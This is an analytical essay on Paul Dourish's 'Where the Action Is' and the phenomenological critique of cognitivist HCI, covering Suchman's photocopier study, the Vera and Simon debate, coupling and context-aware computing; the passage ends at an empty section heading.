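# Paul Dourish's "Where the Action Is" and the embodied critique of cognitivist computing

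## What view of mind and computing was the book written against?

*Where the Action Is: The Foundations of Embodied Interaction* (2001) is a book by the Scottish computer scientist Paul Dourish. He worked in Xerox's research laboratories in Cambridge, England, and Palo Alto, California, before joining the University of California, Irvine, in 2000. The book is about human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies and designs how people use computers. Dourish wanted to ground the field in phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience, which Edmund Husserl began around 1900. The book opens with a history of interaction, then describes research on interfaces that people handle as physical objects and research that brings sociology into design. The fourth and fifth chapters explain the philosophy and build a theory on it, the sixth covers design, and the seventh concludes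 the book.

In his own summary of *Where The Action Is* (2001), Dourish opposes the Cartesian separation of mind from body. He says phenomenologists trace the idea of disembodied reason to philosophers' focus on moments when someone has to stop and solve a problem, which overlooks the absorbed, unreflective activity that fills the other 99% of life. In computing, the idea took the more specific form of cognitivism, the view that thinking is the processing of internal representations and that action carries out the results. A representation here is something inside a mind or machine that stands for something in the world, as an entry in a robot's memory might stand for a box.

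### Model, search, execute

In the mid-1960s, the Stanford Research Institute began building Shakey, a robot meant to find its way through a series of rooms and move specified objects between them. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, whose work did much to turn HCI against cognitivism, used Shakey as her standard example. She explains in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985) that a program called STRIPS worked out what the robot should do. Each available action had preconditions, which had to hold before the robot took it, and effects, which held afterward.

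Suppose the goal is to move a box into the next room. The program searches for an action that would achieve this, such as pushing the box through the doorway. It then treats the preconditions of pushing (the robot is beside the box, the doorway is clear) as new goals and searches for actions that achieve them. It works backward until it reaches the current state in its model. The resulting chain of actions is the plan, which the robot carries out from first to last.

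The plan was awkward to execute. A second program, PLANEX, monitored progress through the plan, not the robot's actual movements. After each step, PLANEX updated the model as if the robot had moved accordingly, and added a margin of error. The system used a camera to check Shakey's actual position and correct the model only when the accumulated error grew large enough.

Early HCI researchers pictured the user in much the same way. In *Seeking a Foundation for Context-Aware Computing*, an essay that condenses the book's argument, Dourish traces the field to a union of cognitive psychology and computer science. Its classic text was *The Psychology of Human-Computer Interaction* (1983), by Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell. They modelled the user as three linked processors, one for perception, one for thought and one for movement, each with a cycle time of roughly a tenth of a second.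 Their method broke a task into goals, elementary operators, methods for reaching the goals and rules for choosing among methods. To predict how long someone needs to delete a word, the analyst adds up the times for the operators involved, such as about 1.1 seconds to point with a mouse and about 1.35 seconds for mental preparation.

The resemblance to Shakey reflects the decades Newell had spent building problem-solving programs with Herbert Simon. The method gave useful predictions for practised people doing routine work without mistakes. It did not cover people confused by an unfamiliar machine, and Suchman chose to film people in that situation.

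### Dreyfus on rules and background

The philosophical attack began earlier and aimed at AI. Hubert Dreyfus, who taught for most of his career at Berkeley, published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972 and a new edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, in 1992. His target was symbolic AI, the attempt to produce intelligence by manipulating explicit symbols under formal rules. He argued that its practitioners owed their confidence to four assumptions that they took for established facts:

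- The biological assumption: the brain processes information in discrete operations, with some equivalent of on-off switches.
- The psychological assumption: the mind operates on bits of information according to formal rules.
- The epistemological assumption: a theorist can express all knowledge, including practical skill, in such rules.
- The ontological assumption: the world consists of facts that hold independently of one another, so that a program can store them one at a time.

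These assumptions are not equally important. Neurophysiology could refute the biological assumption without affecting the others. The epistemological assumption is the hardest to refute because it is weaker than the psychological one. It requires only that rules could reproduce what people do, not that people follow rules in their heads. Dreyfus answered it with the example of a cyclist. A physicist can write a formula that relates the curve of the bicycle's path to its speed. The formula can describe the rider's skill without explaining it, because the rider does not follow the formula consciously and need not be following it unconsciously.

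Dreyfus used a regress argument to show that rules would also fail to *reproduce* everyday competence. Any rule of conduct holds only in suitable circumstances, so whoever applies it must judge whether the circumstances are suitable. A second rule for making that judgement would itself require a judgement, and so on. In his view, people escape the regress because they have bodies, needs and an upbringing among other people, and against that background some features of a situation already stand out as relevant. Dreyfus denied that this background is just more facts. If he was right, a programmer cannot supply it by adding entries to a database. The argument applies most directly to knowledge that somebody has to write out, and systems that learn from examples raise a different question.

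### Winograd and Flores on computers as reasoners

Terry Winograd came to similar doubts from inside the field. Around 1970 he had written SHRDLU, a program that conversed in typed English about a simulated table of blocks and became a showpiece of symbolic AI. In 1986 he and Fernando Flores, a former Chilean government minister, published *Understanding Computers and Cognition*. They drew on Martin Heidegger, a student of Husserl, who observed that a person absorbed in a task uses a tool without paying attention to it until something goes wrong.

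Winograd and Flores used everyday examples, several of which Vera and Simon (1993) quote in *Situated Action* in order to dispute them. A driver rounds a bend without thinking about how far to turn the steering wheel. A person sending an email, by contrast, gets an error message about a "mailbox server" that is reloading, and has to think about engineering that has nothing to do with the email. Winograd and Flores called this kind of interruption a breakdown and wanted designers to anticipate breakdowns.

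Winograd and Flores argued against seeing the computer as a reasoner because someone has to interpret a situation before any reasoning about it can start. Theories of decision describe a manager as someone who selects from a space of alternatives, but Winograd and Flores asked for whom that space exists. An observer who describes the manager's situation as a set of options with properties has already interpreted it, and a programmer has to finish that interpretation before the program can search anything. The machine then works within someone else's understanding of the problem. Their practical advice was to build tools that draw on people's own perception and understanding, because a partial imitation of human abilities will fail in ways its users cannot make sense of. A designer could accept this advice without any view on whether machines might one day think.

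### Suchman's photocopier

Suchman's study began with a commercial problem. Duguid (2013), in *On rereading*, recalls that a copier with many functions gave Xerox little advantage if customers could use only three or four of them, the same ones competitors offered. Longer instructions overwhelmed people, so Xerox turned to an "expert help system", a program that would guide the user through each job on a display attached to the machine.

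Suchman was working at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory, and Dreyfus sat on her thesis committee. But her method came from ethnomethodology, Harold Garfinkel's study of how people make their conduct orderly and understandable to one another. In one of Garfinkel's experiments, students put yes-or-no questions about their personal problems to a counsellor in another room, who answered at random. The students found advice in the answers. Suchman writes in *Plans and Situated Actions* that when a reply contradicted an earlier one, they decided that the counsellor had learned more in the meantime or had some deeper purpose. People are also ready to find sense in what machines do.

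The help system followed the planning model closely. It first asked whether the original was a bound document, how many copies the user wanted, and whether to print on both sides. It used the answers to select a plan, which it displayed as a series of instructions. The last instruction on each display called for an action that a sensor could detect, such as closing a cover, and the sensor's signal brought up the next display. The program chose each instruction by starting from the final step and working back to the first unmet condition, much as STRIPS did. The designers assumed that anyone following the instructions was carrying out the plan.

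Often this went well. One pair restarted a job after finding that their original was larger than standard paper, and the system skipped the instructions they had already carried out. The program had no record of what they had done, though it appeared to remember. It skipped the instructions because the closed cover met its condition.

Suchman videotaped first-time users and encouraged them to work in pairs so that they would tell each other what they thought was going on. She transcribed the tapes in four columns. The first two recorded what the users said and did that the machine couldn't detect, and the few actions it could. The last two recorded what the machine showed the users and the designers' reason for showing it. The troubles came from mismatches between what the users said and did undetected, in the first column, and the designers' reasoning, in the last.

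One pair wanted five two-sided copies of a bound document. The copier could produce these only from loose sheets, so the procedure began by making a single unbound master. The pair copied the first page and made no mistake, but they found one sheet in the tray where they expected five and concluded that something had failed. The display correctly showed the next instruction, but one of them asked, "What do we do then?" and both studied the display in silence.

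The opposite case was worse. Two users needed four copies of a three-page document. They put only the first page in the feeder, as they would have on an older copier, although the instruction was to load all the pages. The sensor detected paper, the display moved on, and the machine printed four copies of page one. "So it made four of the first?" one user asked. The display showed that the copies had been made, which she could take as a yes. She put in page two. The program was still finishing the previous job and displayed an instruction to remove the originals. The exchange stalled, with the user and the machine each waiting for the other.

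A person watching the tape could diagnose the error from that one question, but the machine had no access to it. Suchman concluded that the designers had substituted a description of the user's situation for access to the situation itself, and that mishaps two people would repair in seconds became fatal as a result. She acknowledged in a footnote that a better sensor could count the pages, but added that every such test stands in for something an observer learns from the users' talk, and that some versions of the problem are easier to solve with tests than others.

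Suchman's broader conclusion about plans was that action is "situated", meaning that people work it out moment by moment in its circumstances, with plans as one resource among others. She compared a plan to a map. A map can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller can see it too, but the traveller has to work out on the spot how the map corresponds to the ground. Plans are usefully vague for the same reason. Saying that somebody acted according to a plan therefore leaves open the main question of how they fitted the plan to what they found.

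Suchman never said that people do not plan, though readers have often taken her argument that way. Her preface contrasts the European navigator, who charts a course and keeps to it, with the navigator from Truk in Micronesia, who sets off toward an objective and steers by wind, waves and stars. She then claims that all action, "however planned or unplanned", is at bottom of the Trukese kind, including the European's. Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator* quotes her much later saying that people definitely make plans and find them useful, but that a plan does not literally get anyone from here to there.

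Suchman's tapes show in detail how a design that attributes a plan to its user goes wrong. They give weaker support to her wider conclusion that human action in general does not come from plans, a claim she brought to the copier from ethnomethodology and illustrated there. The tapes cover only beginners using one machine, and they don't show how often such failures occur. She chose beginners because their troubles expose work that experts no longer show.

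### The cognitivist reply

Vera and Simon challenged the wider claim. Simon was one of the founders of AI, and the journal *Cognitive Science* devoted a special issue to the dispute in January 1993. Vera and Simon grouped Suchman, Winograd and Flores with some builders of robots and game-playing programs under the label "situated action", while admitting that the group did not share a single doctrine.

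Vera and Simon defined a symbol as a pattern that a system can compare with other patterns and that designates something, whether an object, a sensation or a movement. Symbols need not be words, and the system need not be aware of them. The driver on the bend can therefore be unaware of the steering wheel and still be processing symbols. On their account, perception encodes the scene as "road curves to the left", a stored rule links that symbol to "turn to the left", and the motor system decodes the result into arm movements, all of which practice has made unconscious. They rightly object that how an activity feels does not settle whether the mechanism producing it is symbolic.

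Vera and Simon treated programs the same way. Philip Agre and David Chapman had written Pengi, which played a video game without planning ahead. It kept track of things by their current role, such as "the-block-I'm-pushing", and Agre and Chapman denied that these were symbols in the traditional sense. Vera and Simon replied that a label for whatever fills a role still denotes something, and so is a symbol.

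Vera and Simon disputed an example in the 1987 book version of Suchman's thesis, in which a canoeist studies a set of rapids and plans a route, but in the water abandons the plan and relies on skill. They objected that experienced canoeists would find this very odd. They argued that a good plan for rapids includes both a broad route and strategies for getting back to it after a deviation, and that most human plans are probably conditional in this way. They read Suchman as denying any causal relation between plans and actions. Her claim is milder, since she writes in the same passage that the plan's purpose is to get the canoeist into the best position to use those skills. Vera and Simon concede in a footnote that she "retreated a bit" there.

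Suchman answered in the same issue, in *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action* (1993). William Clancey, an AI researcher who had built expert systems, replied differently. In *Situated Action* (1993), he rejected the hypothesis that structures in the brain are similar in kind to the symbols people create and use. According to his abstract, the representations in a cognitive model are stored descriptions made by a human interpreter. Those in the brain are neither fixed in form nor written in an inner language. Clancey allowed that the word "symbol" can usefully cover words, smoke signals and neural maps, but he held that a science of symbol processing must distinguish these forms of representation.

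Clancey had found the weakness in Vera and Simon's position. They were willing to count the activation of a single neuron as a symbol. Under such a broad definition, almost any system that responds selectively to its surroundings is symbolic, including Pengi, and the thesis that intelligence is symbolic loses much of its content. It no longer implies, for instance, that a person crossing a room consults anything like Shakey's model.

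The claim that intelligent action needs no internal states that represent the world did not survive the exchange in any strong form, though Suchman's copier study had never depended on it. Both sides accepted that people plan and then adjust. They also agreed that designers should study how people actually use computers, a claim Vera and Simon said they could "heartily endorse". They still disagreed about what needs explaining, and no experiment in the special issue could have settled that. Vera and Simon treated adjusting a plan to circumstances as more processing of the same sort, which further rules could capture. Suchman thought this adjustment was the very thing to explain, and that people do much of it together, in talk, which a model of one person's mind will miss. *Situated cognition*, a paper written soon afterwards, argued that Vera and Simon had rebutted many of their opponents'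 claims but overlooked an important reading of them, and that the whole debate rested on puzzles long familiar in philosophy and psychology.

### What Dourish took from each

Dourish owes more to Suchman than to Dreyfus or to Winograd and Flores, although summaries of this history tend to draw a straight line from Dreyfus through the others to him. He presents her as the person who applied ethnomethodology to problems of interaction, and he is careful to say that she "does not reject" plans. He traces her approach back through Garfinkel to Alfred Schutz, who had studied with Husserl and brought phenomenology into sociology. A decade later, in *Where the Action Was, Wasn't, Should Have Been, and Might Yet Be*, Dourish described *Where the Action Is* as partly an attempt to lead readers from the novelty of physical interfaces back to concerns that ethnomethodologists already had.

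Winograd and Flores had made Heidegger familiar in HCI. Dourish accepts their distinction between a tool one acts through and a tool one looks at, but says he has a slightly different aim, which is to draw on Heidegger's account of how meaning arises in action.

The essay does not cite Dreyfus, and Andrew Sneddon's 2002 review of *Where the Action Is* lists among the book's possible faults that it discusses him only "incidentally". Some of his influence may have reached Dourish through Suchman. But Dreyfus's main thesis was that there are things computers cannot do, whereas Dourish was writing about how people use them. A machine that proved Dreyfus wrong would not make the photocopier any less confusing to its users.

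## What does Dourish mean by embodied interaction, and does the argument work?

In the late 1990s two groups of HCI researchers were trying to get beyond the lone user at a screen, and they worked largely apart. Dourish thought they were engaged in the same project. In *Seeking a Foundation for Context-Aware Computing*, Dourish argues for this in four steps:

1. Tangible computing (interfaces in which people handle physical objects linked to computation) and social computing (design informed by sociological accounts of how people act together) look unrelated.
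2. Both rely on people's participation in a physical and social world, which Dourish calls embodiment.
3. Phenomenologists have analysed this participation for a century.
4. Their work can therefore serve as a foundation for both kinds of computing.

### A map and a meeting place

The metaDESK, which Brygg Ullmer and Hiroshi Ishii of the MIT Media Lab described in 1997, is a table that displays a map and holds small models of landmarks. When the user slides a model, the map slides with it. With two models on the table, the user can rotate or enlarge the map by moving one relative to the other. The user can also move a lens across the table to show a region in more detail. The metaDESK lets the user work with both hands instead of through a mouse's single point of control.

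In *Embodied Interaction*, an article he drafted in late 1999, Dourish treats the metaDESK as perhaps the best-developed system of its kind. One of his examples of social computing is Orbit, a program for group work. Its design draws on the sociologist Anselm Strauss, who held that people act as members of "social worlds", each formed by what a group does together. Geraldine Fitzpatrick turned this theory into a framework for designers, in which every social world has a "locale" made up of the sites and technology its members use. Five people who draft a budget together and also run a reading group belong to two social worlds and need two locales, even if all their files are on one server.

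The metaDESK and Orbit have no technology in common, but Dourish argues that they belong together because both make use of how people already deal with the world. An ordinary desktop interface borrows the look of office objects such as folders and wastebaskets. Tangible and social computing draw instead on the way the everyday world works. *Design Your Life* (2021), a paper on technology for autistic adults, quotes that last phrase from the book with approval.

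### What counts as embodied

Dourish defines embodiment more than once. On page 100 he gives a definition he calls naive, that embodiment means having a physical form and acting through it. On the next page he widens it to cover anything that by its nature occurs in real time and real space. On page 125 he writes that embodiment "means being grounded in and emerging out of everyday, mundane experience", a sentence that van Dijk (2009), in *Cognition Is Not What It Used to Be*, identifies as typical of Dourish's approach.

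The wider definition includes conversations, which Dourish needs if his argument is to cover social computing. He counts a conversation as embodied because the speakers produce its order as they go, each responding to what the other has just said, in a particular place and with a shared history, and not because speech consists of vibrations in the air. "Fine" can accept an invitation or end a quarrel, and the listener can tell which only from the circumstances. A geometrical square, by contrast, is the same wherever anyone thinks of it. Dourish therefore says that embodiment denotes "participative status" and not physical reality.

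Dourish also gives two definitions of embodied interaction that don't quite match. On page 3, it is interaction with computer systems that occupy our physical and social world and exploit that fact in how they interact with us, which limits the term to a kind of system. On page 126, it is "the creation, manipulation, and sharing of meaning through engaged interaction with artifacts", which describes something people do and could apply to using a pencil.

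### What he takes from the philosophers

Dourish calls his survey of the philosophy a "whirlwind tour", as Zhou (2024) notes in *Inflation of Interactivity?*, and he takes something different from each thinker.

Dourish takes from Husserl the principle that lived experience comes before abstraction. People knew four-sided plots of land, for example, before anybody defined a square. Husserl, who had trained as a mathematician, believed that science was in crisis because it had lost touch with the practical concerns behind it. Scientists worked with dimensionless points and frictionless surfaces and forgot where these ideas came from.

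Heidegger applied the principle more radically. In Dourish's account, Husserl still asked how a mind assigns meaning to what it perceives, whereas Heidegger held that we act in a world that already has meaning, organised around our physical abilities and shaped by a history of social practice. A person entering a kitchen sees a place to cook, without first perceiving shapes and working out their uses.

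Schutz wanted to explain intersubjectivity, or how two people who have access only to their own thoughts and experiences can come to understand each other. He answered that people assume they live in a common world and that others have intelligible reasons for what they do, then work out the rest as they go. Garfinkel adopted the idea that understanding each other is a practical problem for the people involved, and studied how they solve it.

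Maurice Merleau-Ponty treated perception as an activity of a creature with a body. Dourish borrows from Dreyfus three meanings of embodiment in Merleau-Ponty: the body's size and shape, the skills it has acquired, and the abilities it has picked up from a culture. Ludwig Wittgenstein, in his later work, held that a word's meaning lies in its use. People learn what "check" means by playing chess or eating in restaurants, and the word has no meaning beyond its use in these activities.

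Dourish's argument depends most on Heidegger and Schutz. The main thesis, that meaning arises in action, comes from Heidegger, and Schutz provides the link to the sociology that HCI researchers were already using. On his page for the book, Dourish names these two and Wittgenstein as his main sources. He does not list Merleau-Ponty, who had the most to say about actual bodies, and this fits a concept in which participation matters more than anatomy. His choice of thinkers changed as he worked. The 1999 draft does not mention Schutz, and puts Wittgenstein under "other approaches" beside the psychologist J. J. Gibson.

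### Do they share one idea?

In that draft Dourish concedes that "theoretical purists may bristle" at seeing these names together, and says he does not mean to suggest their views are affiliated or even commensurable. That caveat is reasonable in a survey of influences, but it is more of a problem for the argument, because if the philosophers were analysing different things, HCI may have no single account of participation to borrow.

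Husserl fits badly, since Dourish himself says that Husserl kept Descartes's separation of mind and body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger* adds that Husserl understood phenomenology as a science of essences, a view Heidegger came to reject. Wittgenstein was not a phenomenologist in the usual sense and offered no theory of lived experience.

The most serious conflict is between Heidegger and Schutz, the two thinkers Dourish relies on most. Schutz starts from separate people, each with access only to their own experience, and asks how they come to understand each other. Heidegger denies in section 26 of *Being and Time* (1927) that people ever start out separate. On his view, living with others is part of being a person, so there is no gap for empathy or inference to close. In a study of Orbit, a follower of Schutz might look for the assumptions each member makes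 about the others, while a follower of Heidegger might look at the shared routines that make most such assumptions unnecessary.

The five do share the view that practice comes before theory, so abstract descriptions of what people do depend on the doing and cannot replace it. This agreement is substantial enough to count against the model of planning and execution that Suchman attacked, but it is much less than a shared theory of embodiment. Dourish can proceed without one because Garfinkel had already turned intersubjectivity into something to study by watching people, and a researcher can do that without deciding between Schutz and Heidegger. The drawback is that the argument then depends on ethnomethodology for much of what it attributes to phenomenology.

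### Meaning and coupling

The book's fifth chapter builds a theory on this background. Dourish divides meaning into three aspects. Ontology concerns which things there are and how they relate. The designers of a hotel system, for example, make an ontological choice when they decide whether a reservation belongs to a room, a day or a guest. Intersubjectivity concerns shared understanding. Designers have to convey to users how the system works, and users have to develop common ways of working with it. Intentionality is the property of being about something, as words and thoughts are. In Dourish's theory, it links what a person does at the interface with what the person means by it.

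Dourish argues that the meaning of a technology comes from how people use it, so designers can only influence that meaning, though they usually suppose that they fix it. For example, many people mark an email they have read as unread so that they will remember to answer it. The button's label describes a state of the message, but the user means "deal with this tomorrow", and colleagues who share an inbox may learn to read the unread mark that way too.

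This also changes the explanation of why tangible interfaces work, when they do. Dourish thinks they work mainly because they give people new ways to explore and develop what the technology means for them. He accepts only on a superficial level that they work because people are good at handling objects. The models on the metaDESK are no easier to push around than blocks of wood that stand for nothing, but they matter because they stand for buildings.

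Dourish uses "coupling" to mean how closely two things are coordinated and how that coordination is maintained or broken. A person levering up a rock couples the lever to the rock and their arm to the lever. Coupling is connected to intentionality because what people mean by an action can depend on what they are coupled to at the time.

### The mouse at the edge of the pad

Dourish's main illustration is an ordinary computer mouse. In normal use, the hand, mouse and cursor move together so reliably that they act as one, and the user thinks about selecting a file or about the work the file is for. Heidegger called a tool in this condition ready-to-hand, meaning that one acts through it. If the mouse reaches the edge of its pad before the cursor reaches the file, the user notices the mouse, picks it up and puts it back in the middle. In Dourish's account, the mouse has then become present-at-hand,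 meaning that one attends to it as an object.

The chain can fail at other points. A broken mouse disrupts the coordination between mouse and cursor. If the computer is too busy to respond, hand, mouse and cursor still move together, but pressing a button no longer has any effect on the program. The point of failure changes what the user is dealing with, so the same patch of the screen can be a set of pixels, a button, or the act of printing a document.

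When a user lifts the mouse at the edge of the pad to reposition it, the cursor stays where it is. The user has deliberately broken the coupling between mouse and cursor, and restores it a moment later. Using a tool well includes being able to let go of it, look at it and take it up again. Dourish concludes that people must be able to manage coupling in order to manage meaning.

This is his objection to the "invisible interface", a goal that Donald Norman and others had set for computing in the late 1990s. Critics of word processors liked to say that they just wanted to write, as one can with a pen. Dourish answers that they have forgotten the years they spent learning to use one. A practised writer thinks about words and sentences and not about marks on paper, but the pen is still there, and an invisible pen would be hard to use. In his view the advocates of invisible interfaces confuse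 coupling with visibility. He expected interfaces to become more visible, in the sense of being open to a wider range of engagements. (Norman praised the book anyway.)

The objection is sound against an interface that users cannot inspect when something goes wrong. Dourish and the sociologist Graham Button had made a similar point about software abstractions, which hide how a program works and so deprive users of information that might help them decide what to do next. The objection is less effective against Mark Weiser, the Xerox researcher who wanted to embed computers in walls, pens and notepads. Weiser thought that good technology recedes into the background during use, and Dourish himself places embodiment at the heart of Weiser's programme in his 2001 essay. The two positions are compatible if receding is a temporary effect of skilled use rather than a permanent property that a designer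 can build in.

Some devices don't need the user's engagement. Van Dijk describes the Wigo, a bottle-shaped object designed to make people aware of their stress. It senses stress in how its owner rolls and wiggles it and responds with movements the owner can feel. He then imagines a version that lowers stress directly, without the owner noticing, much as a pacemaker works. This device would be embodied in the sense that it depends on a close coupling between body and machine, but the owner's experience would play no part in explaining how it worked. Dourish's argument holds for tools that people act through, but it explains little about devices that act on people, except when they malfunction and someone has to find out why.

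### Does Heidegger say this about breakdown?

In section 15 of *Being and Time*, Heidegger argues that a tool's purpose makes it what it is, and that this purpose refers to other tools and tasks. *The Embodiment of Objects* gives the example of a frying pan, which makes sense as a frying pan only along with fire, oil and food. In section 16, Heidegger considers three disturbances: a tool is damaged, a tool is missing, or something stands in the way of the work. Each reveals the network of purposes that the person had been relying on without noticing. *Coming out as an autistic researcher* locates the breakdown in the hammer's references to other things, not in a change in its properties.

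Dourish goes further in the 1999 draft, attributing to Heidegger the view that the mouse exists as a mouse only because it can become present-at-hand, and that it takes on its existence as an entity when it does. This gets the order backwards, since for Heidegger the mouse is a mouse because people point and select with it. Losing its grip on the pad can reveal that role only if the role already exists. Dourish's account of coupling requires only a weaker claim about attention, that users single out the mouse as a separate object when it stops working properly.

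The word "present-at-hand" raises a second problem. Heidegger has an intermediate condition, the unready-to-hand, in which a tool has become a nuisance but the person is still trying to work with it. Dotov, Nie and Chemero (2010), in *A Demonstration of the Transition from Ready-to-Hand to Unready-to-Hand*, tried to produce this condition experimentally, also with a mouse. Their participants steered a dot around a screen in a game resembling sheep-herding, and for a few seconds in the middle the experimenters made the pointer jump about. They also had the participants count backwards aloud by threes.

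In the first experiment, Dotov and colleagues tracked the hand movements of six people using a mouse. During smooth play, small fluctuations in these movements were correlated over long stretches of time, which the researchers take as a sign that person and tool are working as one system. The correlation weakened but did not quite disappear when the pointer malfunctioned, and it came back afterwards. In the second experiment, the nine people included in the analysis counted more slowly during the malfunction and then recovered. The researchers describe the faulty mouse as unready-to-hand. They suggest that it would have become present-at-hand only if the pointer had stopped responding altogether.

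These are small experiments, and the counting result is weaker evidence than it looks. Most theories of attention would predict that people count more slowly when a game gets harder, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not directly measure where attention went. Still, the classification is right as a reading of Heidegger. By that standard the edge of the mousepad is a very mild disturbance, since experienced users lift the mouse and put it down again without interrupting a sentence. The correction fits Dourish's theory because he describes coupling as a matter of degree, which a simple switch between two conditions would not allow.

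### A foundation for what?

The mouse example raises a question about the whole argument, because a mouse belongs to the desktop computer that tangible and social computing were supposed to leave behind. Looking back in 2013, Dourish wrote that working at a desk with mouse and keyboard "is also 'embodied'". He said he had never meant the term to separate some interfaces from others, and that he most wanted to make its relevance to traditional interfaces clearer in the book. The definition on page 3 had encouraged the reading he was trying to correct, because it refers to systems that exploit their place in our world.

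If all interaction is embodied, then command lines and spreadsheets rely on embodiment too, and the foundation that tangible and social computing share is a foundation for all of HCI. This is a broader claim than the one Dourish set out to defend, but in one respect it is less useful, because it gives a designer no reason to prefer the metaDESK to a map on a screen. The theory does supply questions to ask about both, such as what the user is coupled to, how the user can tell when a coupling has failed, and whether other people can follow what the user is doing. Finding out which map works better for people would require watching them use both.

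## What did the book change in HCI, and what did its critics say?

If users make the meaning of a technology, designers may wonder what is left for them to do. Dourish answers in his sixth chapter with six principles, which a set of class notes, *Dourish, Where the Action Is, Chapter 6* (2010), lists:

1. Computation is a medium.
2. Meaning arises on several levels at once.
3. Users, not designers, create meaning and communicate it.
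4. Users, not designers, also manage coupling.
5. Embodied technologies take part in the world they represent.
6. Embodied interaction turns action into meaning.

Dourish offers the design principles on his page for the book as a way to analyse existing systems and a guide to building new ones. Several restate the theory in a form that designers can remember. The fifth, for instance, applies to a shared calendar, which represents people's time and also changes how they spend it. The third and fourth matter most because they take decisions away from the designer.

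### Two principles and a shared folder

Suppose some colleagues share a folder. A designer who expects to decide what the contents mean might build in three labels, "draft", "under review" and "final", and lock any file marked "final". But the group may use "final" for the version they last sent to the client, and keep editing it. If users create and communicate meaning, the designer should remove the lock and let the group invent its own labels. The software should also show each member how the others use a label, because a convention is only useful if other people can learn it.

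The designer is still responsible for the folder itself. In a passage quoted in *The designer's stance* (2007), Dourish says designers should focus on helping users understand a tool and how to apply it in each situation, rather than on designing how they will use it.

The fourth principle concerns the link between the copies. While the software keeps them coordinated, people can treat them as one report. On a train with a poor connection, the laptop's copy stops matching the server's. A designer who wanted an invisible interface would hide this, but one who followed Dourish would show which files no longer match. The user could also suspend the link on purpose, perhaps to try a drastic cut that nobody else should see yet, and compare the two versions before merging them. In *Where the Action Is*, Dourish also wants a system to describe what it is currently doing with the user's particular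 piece of work. The message "four files waiting for a connection" would do this, but a spinning arrow would not.

This freedom can cause confusion, as Dourish had seen for himself. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About Context* (2004), he recalls a study of engineering work in which people classified information in ways so closely tied to particular uses that others in the same organisation had trouble understanding them. A lock on "final" is crude, but a newcomer soon learns what it does. The third principle doesn't specify how far a group's labels can vary before its members stop understanding one another.

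### A phone that silences itself

The 2004 paper is also the clearest application of the book's ideas. It criticized context-aware computing, which tried to build devices that sense the circumstances of their use and adjust to them. Researchers in this area, including Weiser, cited Suchman as an inspiration. They learned from her that computers ignored the user's situation, and they set out to encode it. In one well-known definition, context was "any information that can be used to characterize the situation of entities".

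Dourish thought they had misunderstood Suchman. He read her as questioning whether any model made in advance could capture how people make sense of a situation, so adding more data to the model would not answer her. He identified four assumptions behind the technical notion of context and proposed an alternative to each. The assumptions and alternatives are easier to compare with an example, such as a phone that uses its owner's calendar and location to silence itself during meetings.

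| Context as something to represent | Context as something people do | The phone |
|---|---|---|
| It is information that a system can encode. | It is a relation: a fact may or may not be relevant to a particular activity. | Being in a meeting is a reason to ignore a sales call, but perhaps not a call from a child's school. |
| Designers can define in advance what it includes. | What it includes changes as the activity goes on. | The group starts waiting for an absent colleague to ring, and the caller's name suddenly matters. |
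| It is stable from one instance of an activity to the next. | It is particular to each occasion. | A ringtone is harmless in a weekly catch-up and appalling while someone is being dismissed. |
| It is separate from the activity that takes place within it. | It arises from the activity. | Business ends early and people stay to gossip, but the calendar still shows a meeting. |

The fourth contrast matters most to Dourish. Two people's location is background to their conversation until one of them remarks that the place is too public, and then it becomes the topic. Nobody could have settled its relevance beforehand. He finds the same pattern in the work of Harvey Sacks, the founder of conversation analysis, who studied how people make things ordinary. Someone who says "I saw an accident on my way to the bank" presents the accident as news and the trip as needing no explanation. The listener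 accepts this by not asking about the trip.

Dourish still wanted designers to address context, by building systems that help people work it out for themselves. One of his projects displayed the state of a computer's network security so that users could judge whether it was secure enough for their task. In another, people organised documents by laying them out on the screen like cards on a table, and the software detected the piles and columns they had made. A phone designed along these lines would show that it had silenced itself and why, and make the change easy to reverse.

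The argument shows that a calendar entry and a location are not what people mean by being in a meeting, but it doesn't show that the self-silencing phone is a bad product. A crude rule that guesses correctly nineteen times out of twenty may suit the phone's owner well if she can see and undo the mistake. Dourish's security display also depends on representing some context, the machine's own state, which he describes as "more fixed" than human context. He says that the engineering and phenomenological views of context are incompatible, but his examples suggest that in practice the system can represent its own state while people interpret what that state means for them.

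### Reviewers and a third paradigm

Early reviewers disagreed about how well the book handled its philosophy. Sneddon, a philosopher, found the survey of phenomenology hurried and the language imprecise, but thought both good enough for a short book with practical aims. Diane Gromala, who reviewed it in 2003 with artists in mind, found the philosophy clear and compelling and the design principles "less developed". Matthew Chalmers's nine-page *Book Review* (2005) appeared in *Computer Supported Cooperative Work*, a journal for researchers who take the social approach that Dourish wanted to unite with tangible interfaces. Chalmers had a related idea, "seamful" design, which lets users see and exploit the joins between systems, such as gaps in wireless coverage.

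Sneddon also observed that the central idea was really "embeddedness" in physical and social settings. Dourish would have avoided a good deal of trouble by using that word.

By 2007, HCI researchers counted the book as part of their field's history. *The Three Paradigms of HCI* (Harrison, Tatar and Sengers, 2007) divided that history into three paradigms according to the metaphors researchers used for interaction. In the first, engineers fitted machines to their operators, asking for example whether pilots could use complicated controls without error. In the second, cognitive scientists treated the person and the computer as two information processors exchanging signals. In the third, researchers treat interaction as the making of meaning, and a device and its setting help to define each other.

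Each metaphor makes some problems central and others marginal. An ambient display, such as a lamp whose colour changes with the weather forecast, is meant to stay at the edge of attention. In a standard usability test, people have to concentrate on it, which defeats its purpose. Harrison and colleagues thought problems like this needed different methods and that the field kept forcing them into the information-processing model.

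Harrison and colleagues make embodied interaction a theme of the third paradigm, and say that Dourish's book introduced many people in HCI to aspects of embodiment. They also warn, as he would, against treating having a body as the paradigm's defining feature. They first called the paradigm the "phenomenological matrix". In a longer version of the paper, they renamed it "situated perspectives" and cited Dourish's 2004 paper for the view that nobody can fully specify the context in which people use a system.

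Harrison and colleagues were campaigning for HCI's main conference to recognise this kind of work. Their paper is good evidence that the book had become a common reference for researchers dissatisfied with cognitivism, but it gives little information about how most designers worked. They did not claim that the new paradigm had displaced the older ones, since they expected all three to coexist. Dourish wrote in his 2013 epilogue that the book had broken no new ground on embodiment, but had perhaps invited new people into an existing conversation.

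### The missing body

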